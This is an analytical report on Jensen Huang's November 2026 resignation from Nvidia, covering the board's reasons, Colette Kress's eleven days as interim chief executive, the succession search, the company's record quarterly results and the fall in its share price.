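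Jones did not identify the rule that Huang had broken. "Standards" and "cultural norms" are much vaguer than a written code, and the board could invoke them without showing that Huang had breached a specific clause. These vague terms were enough for a resignation, which required no proof of misconduct, but they make it harder to judge whether Nvidia would have treated another manager the same way.

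SEC rules gave the directors a further reason to act. If a company learns that its chief executive has materially departed from the code's rules on matters such as conflicts of interest, and does nothing within a reasonable time, the SEC can treat the inaction as an implicit waiver, which the company must disclose on a Form 8-K. Once the board concluded that Huang had broken such a rule, it could not both ignore the breach and keep it private.

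Other companies have been more open. When Brian Krzanich resigned as chief executive of Intel in 2018, the company announced the same day that he had broken its ban on relationships between managers and their staff. McDonald's dismissed Steve Easterbrook in 2019 over a relationship with an employee and let him keep a large severance package. It later found evidence of relationships with three more employees, sued him and recovered more than $105 million. Nvidia's directors took a similar risk by accepting a resignation before Kim had finished investigating, especially as Reuters reported another relationship within a day.

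### Conduct or national security

Jones cited Huang's conduct as the reason. "Personal behavior" covers the relationships. Jones did not claim that Huang had leaked secrets, broken export controls or endangered national security, and Nvidia has never given any of these as a reason for the resignation.

The order of events supports Jones. The public had known since 29 October that US officials suspected the businesswoman, and The New York Times reported the Rubio memo on 8 November, the day the directors expressed confidence in Huang. If the spying allegations alone had been enough to remove him, the board would probably not have endorsed him that day. It changed its position only after the report about the executive.

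However, the directors may have had more than one reason. The Wall Street Journal attributed the planned ouster to two affairs and reported that one was with a suspected Chinese spy. The Justice Department's National Security Division had taken over the inquiry into Megaspeed, according to an Associated Press report that Hanson cites, and Moolenaar had written to the board hours before the resignation. Secret relationships also make an executive easier to blackmail, so an affair with an employee can be a security problem even if the employee has no connection with China.

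On 12 November several sources told CNN that the intelligence did not prove the businesswoman had spied for Beijing, and that officials disagreed about how strongly it suggested that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her. Hanson reports that one person familiar with the investigation was more worried, and said US intelligence had obtained communications suggesting that someone with close access to Huang and Nvidia was the source of information that had reached Chinese intelligence. This account does not identify the source, and all of these claims come from people CNN did not name.

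When the board reinstated Huang, it said it was satisfied with his "candor" and that his return posed "no national security risk". The directors evidently thought they had to answer both concerns before he could come back. The word "candor" suggests they had doubted whether he was telling them everything. A conduct case would explain that doubt better than an espionage case. Conduct was therefore most likely the immediate cause of his resignation, and the spying allegations made it harder for the directors to forgive.

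### Whether Huang chose to go

Nvidia describes the departure as voluntary, while most of the reporting describes a board that was ready to dismiss him.

| Evidence | Basis | Points towards |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia announced a resignation, not a dismissal | Company release | Choice |
| Huang "voluntarily resigned" | Jones, on the record | Choice |
| Directors were preparing to oust him | Unnamed sources, Wall Street Journal | Pressure |
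| Directors met to consider removing him | Financial Times report | Pressure |
| Trump urged him to stay | Two unnamed sources, New York Times | Unclear |
| Huang had fought to keep his job | Bloomberg account | Pressure |
| Huang "would be honored" to return | Huang, on X | Pressure |

The newspapers may have spoken to some of the same people, so their reports are not fully independent. People who wanted Huang gone also had a reason to tell reporters that the board had already decided, because this would make it harder for him to stay. But the newspapers correctly predicted his departure before he resigned, so their reports are more credible than accounts that sources gave afterwards.

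Only Jones called the departure voluntary on the record, and the word may be accurate in a narrow sense. Under Delaware law, a director or executive can resign by giving notice, without the board's agreement. The unanimous acceptance shows that no director voted against accepting Huang's resignation, but not who first proposed it. Trump's reported call suggests either that Huang still had a decision to make or only that the president thought he did.

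Huang had some bargaining power because the directors could not take away his board seat without him and had no successor ready. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, warned before the meeting that the lack of a successor could make it difficult to remove Huang at once, according to The Straits Times. By resigning, Huang avoided a public dismissal, and the board avoided having to set out a case against him. He most likely resigned because he expected the directors to dismiss him if he refused. Nvidia has not published his resignation letter or the minutes of the meeting, either of which could show whether the directors told him they would.

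## The interim chief executive, the new chair and the search for a successor

When Huang left, the board divided his authority between Kress, who took over running the company, and Jones, who took charge of the board. Nvidia did not name a new president.

| Position | Until the resignation | 12 to 23 November | From 23 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Huang | Kress (interim) | Huang |
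| President | Huang | Nobody named | Huang |
| Chief financial officer | Kress | Kress | Kress |
| Leader of the board | Neal, as lead director | Jones, as chair | Jones, as chair |

### Colette Kress

Kress, who is 59, has spent her career in corporate finance. She worked for Texas Instruments and then for Microsoft, where she became finance chief of the division that sold server software. She then took a senior finance job at Cisco, which makes network equipment. She joined Nvidia as chief financial officer in September 2013, when its annual revenue was about $4 billion, roughly a fiftieth of what it reported for the year to January 2026. Investors knew her well because she had presented the results alongside Huang every quarter since. But she had never been in charge of designing or selling chips.

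In Nvidia's announcement, Jones stressed Kress's knowledge of the "business, customers, operations and financial position" and expressed full confidence in her and the executives around her. Kress promised to build on what Huang had created. She kept the finance job, so the board did not need to find an interim finance chief five days before the quarterly results were due.

Kress's new duties covered operations, investment decisions and the company's public relationships, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in EconoTimes' *Nvidia puts finance chief Colette Kress in charge as interim CEO* (2026). The public relationships were probably the hardest to take over. Huang had personally lobbied Trump on export controls and was the AI industry's best-known salesman, and a finance chief could not build the same relationships in a week.

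"Interim" describes only how long the board expects someone to serve. Unless the board or the bylaws set limits, an interim chief executive can sign contracts and hire and dismiss staff like a permanent one, and those decisions bind the company after the interim leaves. Kress used these powers to bring pay reviews and additional stock awards forward to December to keep engineers from leaving, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Moves Pay Reviews to December After Jensen Huang's Exit* (2026) reported on 20 November. That committed Nvidia to spending after her term ended, although she could not have known then how short it would be.

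Nvidia did not mention any extra pay for Kress in its press release. None appears in the five-line summary of the Form 8-K in secwatch.observer's *Jensen Huang resigns as NVIDIA CEO* (2026), though a summary that short could easily omit it. SEC rules require a company to describe any material pay arrangement it makes with a new chief executive in connection with the appointment. If the terms are not yet settled, the company has to file an amendment once they are. Boards often give an interim chief executive a monthly supplement or a one-off stock award. Kress's target bonus for the year was $1.5 million and Huang's was $4 million, according to a March 2026 filing republished on Boardroom Alpha, a corporate governance data service.

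### The executive team

The same filing lists three other executives with bonus targets identical to Kress's. Ajay Puri ran worldwide field operations, Nvidia's name for sales. Debora Shoquist ran operations, including manufacturing and supply. Timothy Teter was general counsel and company secretary. Nvidia announced no change to their jobs on 12 November.

The directors had deliberately made the four executives equals. In NVIDIA's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026), the company said it had aligned their total target pay to reflect "comparable, significant contributions". So Kress had no formal seniority over the others before 12 November. Nvidia also had no chief operating officer, the executive who would normally step in when a chief executive leaves suddenly.

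No single executive ran engineering either. Jonah Alben had long led the design of Nvidia's graphics processors, and Dwight Diercks had long led software engineering. Bill Dally, the chief scientist, led research, and Ian Buck, a vice president, oversaw products for supercomputers and the largest cloud companies. Huang coordinated these groups, setting the product roadmap and settling disputes between them.

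Huang also had far more direct reports than most chief executives, who usually have around ten. In 2024 he said he had about 60, and in 2025 Business Insider counted 36 on an internal list. He avoided regular one-to-one meetings and preferred to discuss problems in front of the whole group because he thought everyone should hear the same information at the same time. He also wanted fewer layers of management between himself and the engineers.

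This structure made the handover easier in one respect, because dozens of senior people already knew the company's plans and had heard Huang's reasoning, so Nvidia did not depend on one deputy to pass it on. Kress had sat in those meetings for thirteen years. But it also left her with a very large number of people to manage on top of the finance department, and many of them were engineers whose technical arguments she was less qualified than Huang to settle. She could have grouped them under a few deputies, but a reorganisation makes little sense for someone who expects to hand over to a successor.

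On the call with analysts on 17 November, Kress said the leadership had "stood up so strongly" since Huang left, and added, "We've got this." She also said that leaders of TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of Nvidia's chips, were in the office and "fully engaged in helping us", according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chair says the board will not rehire Huang as CEO* (2026). Anshel Sag, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, agreed that Huang's team was capable and expected no near-term effect. His forecast is modest because chip companies fix their designs and order manufacturing capacity long in advance, so even a badly run Nvidia would have kept shipping the same products through November.

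Kress was more candid about morale. When Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked her about keeping staff during the transition, she said employees held "diverse opinions" but that it was "business as usual" for the company, Lichtenberg reported.

### One person in two posts

US law relies on a listed company having a chief executive and a finance chief who can check each other. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires both to certify every quarterly and annual report. Each certifies that they have read the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood and fairly presents the company's finances. They also take responsibility for the controls that produce the figures, and confirm that they have told the auditors and the audit committee about serious weaknesses in those controls and any fraud by management. Both must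 also sign a second certificate. An officer who knowingly signs a false one faces up to ten years in prison, and one who does so wilfully faces up to twenty.

One person may hold both posts. SEC staff accept a single certificate with both titles under the signature, and small companies regularly file this way. The signer's liability is the same, but investors lose the protection of a second officer who might refuse to sign.

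Nvidia may have avoided this problem through timing. The certificates accompany the quarterly report, the Form 10-Q, not the press release that first announces the results. Kress could therefore present the results on 17 November, including record revenue of $115.8 billion, without certifying them. A day later, Insider's *NVIDIA reported $115.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2027* (2026) described the quarterly report as still to come, and the deadline was 4 December. If Nvidia filed before Huang's return, Kress would have had to certify the report as both chief executive and finance chief. From 23 November, Huang had to certify it as chief executive and Kress only as finance chief.

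Huang was in some ways better placed than Kress to sign as chief executive. The officers have to assess the company's disclosure controls as they stood at the end of the quarter, on 25 October, when he was still in charge. But he would be vouching for those controls while the board's lawyers were still investigating matters involving him.

The dual role also affected decisions that need no certificate. A finance chief normally tests whether the company can afford the chief executive's plans, and for eleven days Kress had to do both jobs. The sums were very large, with Insider putting Nvidia's supply commitments at $390 billion. The board could still refuse to approve a large deal, and the internal auditors, the outside auditor PricewaterhouseCoopers and the audit committee continued their work. Nvidia also had a chief accounting officer below Kress, a job Scott Gawel was due to take on 4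 May, according to a Form 8-K that NVIDIA (2026) filed in April. These people could question the figures, but Gawel and the internal auditors worked for the company Kress was now running.

Kress had also been responsible for the disclosures that regulators were reportedly examining, so she would have been reviewing her own work. Lichtenberg gives the example of Singapore. In the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia attributed $10.2 billion of sales, or 22% of revenue, to customers billed there. From the next quarter it classified revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, and Singapore no longer appeared as a separate line. Nvidia said the new method gave a better picture of where its revenue came from. It had also said that over 99% of the controlled data centre computing revenue billed to Singapore was for orders from US-based customers. This explanation may be correct, but a chief executive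 who had not prepared the accounts could have reviewed them more credibly.

### Research on interim chief executives

Most studies of interim chief executives are discouraging. In *The use of an interim CEO during succession episodes and firm performance* (2010), Gary Ballinger and Jeremy Marcel found that companies that used an interim performed worse and had a higher long-term risk of failure. The effect was strongest where the interim was not also the chair of the board, as at Nvidia.

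The comparison cannot show that interim chief executives cause the damage. Companies usually appoint one because their chief executive has left suddenly, often during a scandal or a financial crisis, and such companies would probably do worse than others anyway. Researchers can adjust for past performance and size, but not for all the problems a board knows about. Nvidia was in a scandal but was also more profitable than almost any company in history.

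*Passing Probation* (2015), by Guoli Chen and colleagues, found that interim chief executives tended to use accounting choices to make earnings look better, and that those who did so were more likely to get the job permanently. Strong outside monitoring reduced the effect. Kress may have had a similar incentive, because the board had said it would consider internal candidates. The quarter had ended before she took over, but a company makes many of its accounting estimates after a quarter closes, such as how much unsold stock to write down. As finance chief, she would have overseen those estimates anyway, and nothing suggests that she altered them.

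Both studies concern interim chief executives in general, who typically serve for months. The proposed mechanisms would have little effect in eleven days. Rivals have little time to poach staff, customers cannot easily move their orders, and an interim cannot postpone a major investment long enough to matter. If Huang's absence harmed Nvidia, the harm more likely came from uncertainty over who would run the company next.

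### Harvey Jones as chair

Jones, who is 73, knows the chip industry through companies that supply its design tools. In 1981 he co-founded Daisy Systems, which sold computer systems for designing electronics. He led Synopsys, a major maker of chip design software, from 1987 to 1998, as chief executive for seven years and then as executive chairman. He also co-founded Tensilica, which licensed processor designs, and chaired its board until Cadence bought it in 2013. Since 2004 he has run Square Wave Ventures, his family office.

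This background probably explains part of the choice. The board had just lost its only chip executive, and Jones had run a technology company, while Neal, a trial lawyer, had not. Choosing Neal also posed a practical problem. If he was leading the investigation, as the Financial Times' sources had expected, he would have had to judge Huang's conduct while leading the search for a replacement. Nvidia has not explained why it chose Jones.

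Jones and Brooke Seawell, the head of the audit committee, had ties beyond their long service on Nvidia's board. Seawell was finance chief of Synopsys from 1991 to 1997, while Jones led that company. Jones also sat on the audit committee, so the two directors with much of the responsibility for checking Kress's accounts had worked together for more than thirty years. They may have been good at it, since both understood the finances of technology companies, but neither brought a fresh view.

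As recently as May, the directors argued in the proxy statement that a structure without a chair "best serves our stockholders", and said that any change would take shareholders' views into account. In November they appointed one within hours of Huang's resignation, which left little time to consult anybody. They had good reason to hurry, because with no chief executive on the board and several investigations under way, Nvidia needed one director who could clearly speak for all the directors.

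A chair's power comes from running the board's meetings. The chair usually sets the agenda, decides how long the directors discuss a subject and makes sure they receive the papers they need, but has no authority over employees and casts one vote like any other director. Neal had done some of this as lead director, though he prepared the agenda with Huang. A chair also normally presides when the chief executive is in the room, which Neal had not done.

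Under the company's policies, the independent directors had to designate a lead director only if the board had no chair. With Jones as chair, they no longer had to do so, and Nvidia did not say in its announcement whether Neal would remain lead director.

Jones stayed on as chair after 23 November, so Huang returned to a board with an independent director as its permanent chair. For 33 years, Huang had been the most senior person at full board meetings. The change gives directors a better chance of discussing subjects that Huang would rather avoid, if Jones is willing to raise them.

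Many governance experts favor separating the posts of chair and chief executive, but doing so does not reliably improve a company's results. In *Meta-analytic reviews of board composition, leadership structure, and financial performance* (1998), Dan Dalton and colleagues combined 31 studies, with 69 samples of companies, and found little evidence that combining the posts affected financial performance. However, Nvidia's problem in November was supervision, and a board can miss misconduct for years while profits rise.

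### Succession planning before November

Nvidia had disclosed very little about who would replace Huang. In a short passage on "senior management development" in its May 2026 proxy statement, the company described its flat structure as a form of training. It argued that because many senior managers worked directly with Huang, they saw the whole business and gave the board "a pool of excellent candidates for future promotion". Nvidia did not name a successor, describe an emergency plan or say who would take over if Huang could not work.

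Few companies name a successor publicly, because doing so can unsettle other executives and make the successor a target for recruiters. Nvidia's board may well have had a confidential plan. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to adopt guidelines on management succession, including policies for an emergency. Nasdaq, where Nvidia's shares trade, has no such rule.

Nvidia's board relied on Huang to learn about his possible successors. According to the proxy statement, he chose which senior leaders worked with the board on important projects and periodically updated the directors on how managers were developing. This was the weakness in Nvidia's approach, because a founder with no plans to retire has little reason to promote a rival. The directors seem to have noticed a gap, since after their most recent self-assessment they listed management development among the subjects that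 needed more of their attention.

Kress's appointment was consistent with a simple emergency plan, under which the finance chief steps in while the board looks for someone else. A company with an heir ready would normally appoint that person directly. Apple, for instance, replaced Steve Jobs with Tim Cook on the day Jobs resigned in 2011, after Cook had run the company during Jobs's medical leaves. Nvidia's board, by contrast, had to start a search from the beginning.

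### The search

Nvidia announced on 12 November that it would consider internal and external candidates, and by 17 November it had hired the executive search firm Heidrick & Struggles. Search firms usually agree a job description with the directors, draw up a long list, discreetly ask people whether they are interested, check their records and present a few of them for interview. For a company of Nvidia's size this normally takes several months, partly because the best candidates are already running other organisations.

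Jones wanted a permanent chief executive "as quickly as possible", but told analysts the board "won't expedite the CEO before finding exactly the right person". He was trying to reassure both investors, who wanted the uncertainty to end, and people who remembered how quickly the board had endorsed Huang on 8 November and wanted a more careful decision this time.

He also made relations with Washington part of the job. Jones said of the national security questions around the company, "Our new CEO will have to navigate ..." The board had created the export control committee that day. The ideal candidate now had to understand chips, keep the engineers from leaving and win the trust of officials who suspected that Nvidia's products were reaching China. Investors also wanted to know whether a new chief executive would continue to finance Nvidia's own customers, a practice critics call circular,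 according to AsiaOne.

Nvidia did not publish a list of candidates, so the names in the press came from analysts and bettors. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Names Colette Kress Interim CEO After Huang Resigns* (2026), analysts had discussed Kress and Buck as possible internal successors even before Nvidia announced the resignation, and one saw Buck as a possible longer-term candidate. Buck joined Nvidia in 2004 and helped develop CUDA, the software that lets programmers use its graphics processors for general computing. CUDA is one of the main reasons customers find it hard to switch to another company's chips. Buck appeared with Kress on the call of 17 November, which gave investors a chance to hear him, though she may simply have needed an engineer to answer technical questions.

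The most prominent outsider was Rene Haas, the chief executive of Arm, whose processor designs Nvidia uses under licence. Haas had worked at Nvidia until 2013. He was also involved in Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, which collapsed in February 2022 under pressure from regulators. Arm made him chief executive the same day. His experience would have suited the job, but Nvidia would have had to recruit him from a company its products depend on.

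On 17 November, prices on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events, implied a 25% chance that Haas would become chief executive, 17% for Buck and 9% for Huang. Other people accounted for roughly half of the implied probability. A contract there pays a dollar if the event happens, so a price of 25 cents implies a 25% chance. The prices show what gamblers were willing to pay, not whether the board had spoken to Haas or Buck. Huang's return does not prove the market wrong, since an event with a 9% chance should happen about one time in eleven.

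Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chair, told a Semafor conference that day, "If you don't bring Jensen back, I would not hire an outsider," because Nvidia was "too complicated". Bezos had himself handed Amazon to a long-serving insider, Andy Jassy, in 2021. He was not a neutral adviser, because Amazon buys huge quantities of Nvidia's chips and also designs its own to reduce that dependence.

Research only partly supports his advice. In *Once an outsider, always an outsider?* (2010), Yan Zhang and Nandini Rajagopalan studied 193 chief executives who left office between 1993 and 1998. They found no significant difference between insiders and outsiders in the early years. Later, outsiders gained more from moderate changes of strategy and lost more from drastic ones. This would make an outsider the riskier choice for Nvidia, whose strategy was working, though not necessarily a worse one. The study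 also covers ordinary successions, and probably few of its companies had lost a founder who still ran the company after three decades.

The search ended on 23 November, when the board gave the job back to Huang. Heidrick & Struggles' role in the search had been public for six days, barely enough time to agree a job description and make the first calls.

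## Nvidia's business between 12 and 23 November

Nvidia published record quarterly results on 17 November, five days after it announced Huang's resignation. Revenue for the third quarter of fiscal 2027 was $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier. Of this, $107.6 billion came from data centre products, the chips and networking equipment that Nvidia sells for AI and cloud computing. Net income was $65.3 billion. The adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products, was 74.9%.

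The quarter had ended on 25 October, four days before The New York Times first reported the allegations about Huang. The results therefore show how Nvidia did under him, and Kress only presented them. *‘We’ve got this’* (Dina, 2026) put the figures under a heading about "the first quarter without him", although Huang ran Nvidia for the whole quarter. Only the forecasts, and whatever Nvidia decided or announced after 12 November, date from Kress's time in charge.

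| | August–October 2026 | May–July 2026 | August–October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $115.8bn | $96.2bn | $57.0bn |
| Gross margin (unadjusted) | 74.8% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| Operating expenses | $9.2bn | $8.4bn | $5.8bn |
| Operating income | $77.5bn | $63.7bn | $36.0bn |
| Net income | $65.3bn | $59.7bn | $31.9bn |
| Earnings per share | $2.70 | $2.46 | $1.30 |

Net income grew by only 9% from the summer quarter, while operating income grew by 22%. Net income probably grew more slowly because the summer figure was unusually high, not because the business was weak. NVIDIA's reported net income that quarter was almost $6 billion higher than its adjusted figure, while reported and adjusted operating income were almost the same. The extra profit must have come from outside the main business, most likely from gains on investments. Adjusted earnings per share, which leave such gains out,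 rose by 21%.

Nvidia's revenue was about 6% above analysts' average estimate of $109.1 billion, and its adjusted earnings were $2.68 a share, compared with an estimate of $2.48, according to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026).

Kress's first call with analysts as interim chief executive, that evening, was mostly about business. Jones ruled out Huang's return and any questions about the resignation, and then eight analysts got one question each. Lichtenberg reported that one question was about staff and the change of leadership, and the others were about subjects such as profit margins, the financing Nvidia gives its customers and the outlook for the following year. None of the analysts asked about the company's most difficult problems, which were Singapore and the SEC inquiry that The Wall Street Journal had reported that day.

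### The forecasts

Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, for the quarter ending on 31 January 2027. Oreskovic (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* that even the bottom of that range, about $126 billion, was above the $125 billion that analysts expected. Huang led the company for the first two and a half weeks of the quarter and again from 23 November, so the quarter was not "Jensen-free", and Kress was in charge for about eleven of its 98 days.

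The forecast makes Nvidia's growth look faster than it is because the quarter has an extra week. Nvidia's financial year normally has 52 weeks, but every few years the company adds one to keep the year-end close to the end of January. It earned about $8.9 billion a week over the thirteen weeks of the third quarter, and the forecast works out to about $9.3 billion a week over fourteen. The weekly average would therefore grow 4%, compared with 20% in the quarter before. The real slowdown may be smaller, because deliveries are uneven and Nvidia tends to forecast cautiously.

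Nvidia also expected its gross margin to fall to between 71% and 72%, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, a copy of the company's release. On $130 billion of revenue, that drop would reduce profit by more than $4 billion. Rising component prices had begun to worry the company well before Huang left. In August, Kress had described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and said prices would rise further, Manufacturing Dive reported. She now expected margins to reach their low point in the fourth quarter and recover to 72% or 73% in the next financial year, according to 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the call.

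The same account attributes a rise in operating expenses partly to the extra week and partly to "transition" costs, which could equally mean the change of chief executive or the move to a new generation of chips. These costs are probably small. Nvidia forecast operating expenses of $11 billion, up from $9.2 billion, and growth at the previous quarter's rate plus the extra week would have brought them to about $10.8 billion.

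Kress's most optimistic announcement was about fiscal 2028, which runs from February 2027 to January 2028. In August, Nvidia had forecast 70% revenue growth for that year, according to the trade publication CFO Dive. On 17 November, Kress raised the forecast to 75%. Investors had wondered whether she would scrap it, according to Wheatley.

The forecast growth rate rose by five percentage points, and the base it applied to had also grown. Nvidia's first three quarters and its forecast for the fourth add up to about $424 billion in revenue for fiscal 2027, which 75% growth would take to about $741 billion. The old forecast of 70% would have implied about $700 billion if the last two quarters had only matched analysts' estimates. In the week after the founder resigned, Kress had in effect promised about $40 billion more in revenue.

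Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, took this as evidence that Nvidia could operate without him. He argued that the results could not settle the question but the raised forecasts could. He is partly right, because Kress, the finance chief, would not have raised the forecast if she had expected customers to cancel orders. But she based it on data centres that customers were already building, money they had already raised and components that Nvidia had already ordered. Almost all of that happened under Huang. The forecast therefore shows that his departure had not disrupted Nvidia's plans, but a good year under someone else would be stronger evidence that the company could operate without him.

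Kerravala thought Nvidia had yet to show who would decide its long-term direction. The company had already planned its next two generations of chips, Vera Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman for 2028. A new chief executive would have had the most influence over what came after them, and no forecast for fiscal 2028 could reflect that influence.

### Decisions and announcements

Kress disclosed on the call that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed Hopper chips to China. Hopper is an older generation of Nvidia processors that includes the H200, the chip Huang had persuaded Trump to approve for export in January. Nvidia had sold about $2.4 billion of approved data centre products to China in the third quarter, Dina reported. That was about 2% of its data centre revenue, so losing those sales had little effect on the forecasts, which assumed no sales of AI chips to Chinese data centres. The loss mattered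 more politically, because Huang had used much of his influence in Washington to keep that market open. Nvidia may have stopped the sales while Huang was still in charge.

Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system, was clearly Huang's project. It combines Vera, a general-purpose processor, with Rubin, a graphics processor for AI, and the main version puts 72 Rubin chips in one rack. Nvidia said in its August results that the system was in full production. Vera Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of shipments, a sixth of Nvidia's revenue and the fastest start of any product in the company's history. The largest cloud companies got it running in about a month, half the time its predecessor, Grace Blackwell, had taken, according to Kerravala. By 17 November, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and the specialist cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius were all running it.

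Nvidia also published product announcements on 16 November, during SC26, the year's main supercomputing conference. They probably included several scientific products that the company listed among its highlights the next day, such as Rubin HPC, a graphics processor for simulations, and a rack of Vera processors for scientific computing. The company also introduced Nemotron for Science, which helps researchers build AI agents for their own fields. Chip companies work on such products for years and time the announcements for conferences, so Kress's team only had to decide not to postpone them.

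Nvidia's supply commitments are much larger. The company agrees to buy components and manufacturing capacity years in advance because memory and advanced chip packaging are scarce. These commitments rose from $119 billion in the spring to $279 billion on 26 July, and then to $390 billion by the end of the third quarter on 25 October. Nvidia published the last figure on 17 November, five days into Kress's term, but it had made the commitments while Huang was in charge.

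According to Nvidia's *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary*, $92 billion of the July commitments fell due during the rest of fiscal 2027, $87 billion in fiscal 2028, $88 billion in fiscal 2029 and $12 billion in later years. If fiscal 2028 goes as Kress forecast, making that year's products will cost Nvidia roughly $200 billion, so the $390 billion covers nearly two years of production at that level. The commitments protect Nvidia against shortages but would be expensive if demand fell, and neither Kress nor any other chief executive could reduce them quickly.

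Nvidia has also guaranteed $118 billion of other companies' obligations, according to 东方财富网. Many of these guarantees help neoclouds, specialist cloud companies that rent out Nvidia's chips but lack the credit of Microsoft or Google. A landlord or lender may refuse to deal with a young company unless a financially stronger one promises to pay if it cannot. Nvidia's promise lets the neocloud build a data centre and fill it with Nvidia's products. A fall in demand for AI could reduce Nvidia's sales and trigger the guarantees at the same time. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion.

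When analysts asked about this on the call, Kress said Nvidia would be selective and concentrate its financing on land, power and buildings. She added that all customers paid the same prices, and that Nvidia allocated scarce chips according to whether a customer had its site and money ready. She did not announce any cut to this financing, which had grown under Huang and which she had overseen as finance chief.

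| Item | Size | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Growth forecast for fiscal 2028 | 75%, up from 70% | Kress announced the increase on 17 November |
| End of licensed Hopper sales to China | About $2.4bn in the last quarter | Kress disclosed it on 17 November, exact date unclear |
| Vera Rubin | Nearly $20bn in the last quarter | In full production by August |
| Purchase commitments | $390bn | In place by 25 October |
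| Extra share buybacks | $150bn | Board approved them in September |
| Purchase of Hugging Face | Agreement signed, purchase not complete | September |

Hugging Face runs the most widely used website for sharing open AI models. A strategic purchase like this might have suffered if Huang had stayed away, since a new chief executive could have wanted a different role for the business. Kress only had to keep the deal going as planned for eleven days, and she told analysts that the two companies would expand the platform together.

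She had more freedom over the share buybacks, which leave each remaining share representing a larger part of the business. The board had increased the programme in September, and $227.3 billion remained at the end of the October quarter, NVIDIA reported. In November the company planned to spend all of it by the end of fiscal 2028, according to 东方财富网. That would mean spending about $45 billion a quarter, roughly twice the recent pace, after the shares had become much cheaper.

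### Customers, suppliers and staff

Kress told analysts that Nvidia had talked to its customers, suppliers and partners since the resignation and that they were "100% behind us". She described the period as "business as usual" and cited the visit by TSMC's leaders that week as evidence.

Such support is unsurprising, since TSMC earns a great deal from Nvidia and had good reason to protect its orders. The visit by its leaders could have been a gesture of confidence, a routine meeting or an attempt to find out what was going on, though Kress was unlikely to describe it as the last. Nvidia also said that its supply agreements extended to the end of the decade, so its suppliers were committed whatever they thought of the board.

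Customers had few alternatives. Kress said the cloud companies were using all the Nvidia computing power they had, and that rental prices were rising even for old chips. Some customers had renewed contracts for Hopper chips at up to twice the original price. The cloud companies' backlog of orders had grown from $2 trillion to $2.5 trillion in three months. If a customer had cancelled an order because it was worried about who was running Nvidia, a competitor would have taken the chips.

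The neoclouds had even less reason to complain, because some of them depend on Nvidia for guarantees and investment as well as chips. They could have suffered if a new chief executive had decided the financing was too risky, so Kress's answer about remaining selective was important to them, and she avoided any sudden change.

Reactions inside Nvidia were more varied. Kress acknowledged "diverse opinions" among employees but insisted that they were "committed to doing their life's work" at the company. She decided to bring pay reviews and stock awards forward to December, which suggests that she was not relying on commitment alone to keep them. The fall in the share price had reduced the value of the stock that employees already held, making it easier for competitors to outbid Nvidia. Eleven days is too short to measure the effect on departures. An engineer who decided to leave on 12 November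 would first have needed to find another job, and many would have waited to see who became chief executive.

### The share price

Nvidia's shares fell on 12 November, when the company announced the resignation, and kept falling until the results, according to Wheatley. By then they had lost more than 36% in a month, according to Oreskovic. That month began in mid-October, almost two weeks before the first report about the businesswoman, so the scandal cannot explain all of the fall.

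Nvidia's shares closed at about $155 on 17 November, judging from their price and percentage gain later that evening. With about 24.2 billion shares, the company was worth roughly $3.8 trillion, down from about $5.9 trillion a month earlier. The share price was between 14 and 15 times adjusted annual earnings per share, based on the latest quarter's earnings multiplied by four. That is low for a company that has just doubled its revenue. Many investors evidently doubted that such profits would last, and they could have had several reasons besides Huang's absence.

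Nvidia's shares rose briefly after the results, in the trading that continues with far fewer buyers and sellers once the New York market closes at 4 p.m. They were up by more than 2% when Oreskovic published at 4:38 p.m., by more than 4% in Wheatley's report and by nearly 5%, to about $163, when Lichtenberg published at 7:13 p.m. Investors heard during those hours both that the board did not want Huang back and that Kress expected faster growth, so their reactions to the two can't be separated. The shares had risen more in August, by nearly 10% on the day of Nvidia's results, according to CFO Dive.

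The gain did not last, and AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026), published on 21 November, puts the fall after the results at about 13%. This figure may be unreliable, because the page appears to be automated and elsewhere gives Nvidia's revenue as "1158 billion dollars", ten times too much. If the fall is correct and starts from the close on 17 November, the shares ended the week near $135 and the company had lost almost $500 billion more in market value.

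Other investments were falling too. The market prices shown beside *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* (Wraight, 2026), published on 20 November, had the S&P 500 down by 2% and oil and gold each down by about 3%. Investors also had to consider the SEC inquiry that The Wall Street Journal had reported on 17 November. Nvidia's shares jumped on Monday 23 November, when the board reinstated Huang.

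### What the share price can show about Huang's value

Financial economists' standard method for questions like this is an event study. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market and subtract that expected movement from the actual one. Suppose Nvidia's shares usually move twice as much as the S&P 500. If the index falls by 2%, the shares should fall by about 4% without any news about the company. If they fall by 6%, only the remaining 2 percentage points need another explanation.

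The method works best when an event is a surprise. *An Analysis of the Stock Price Reaction to Sudden Executive Deaths* (1985), by Bruce Johnson and colleagues, used unexpected deaths because investors cannot anticipate them and the deaths usually reveal nothing else about the business. Share prices tended to rise when the executive was a founder, which suggests that investors thought some founders had stayed too long or were preventing a profitable sale. This does not mean that investors thought the same of Huang, but it is a reason not to assume that a founder's departure must destroy value.

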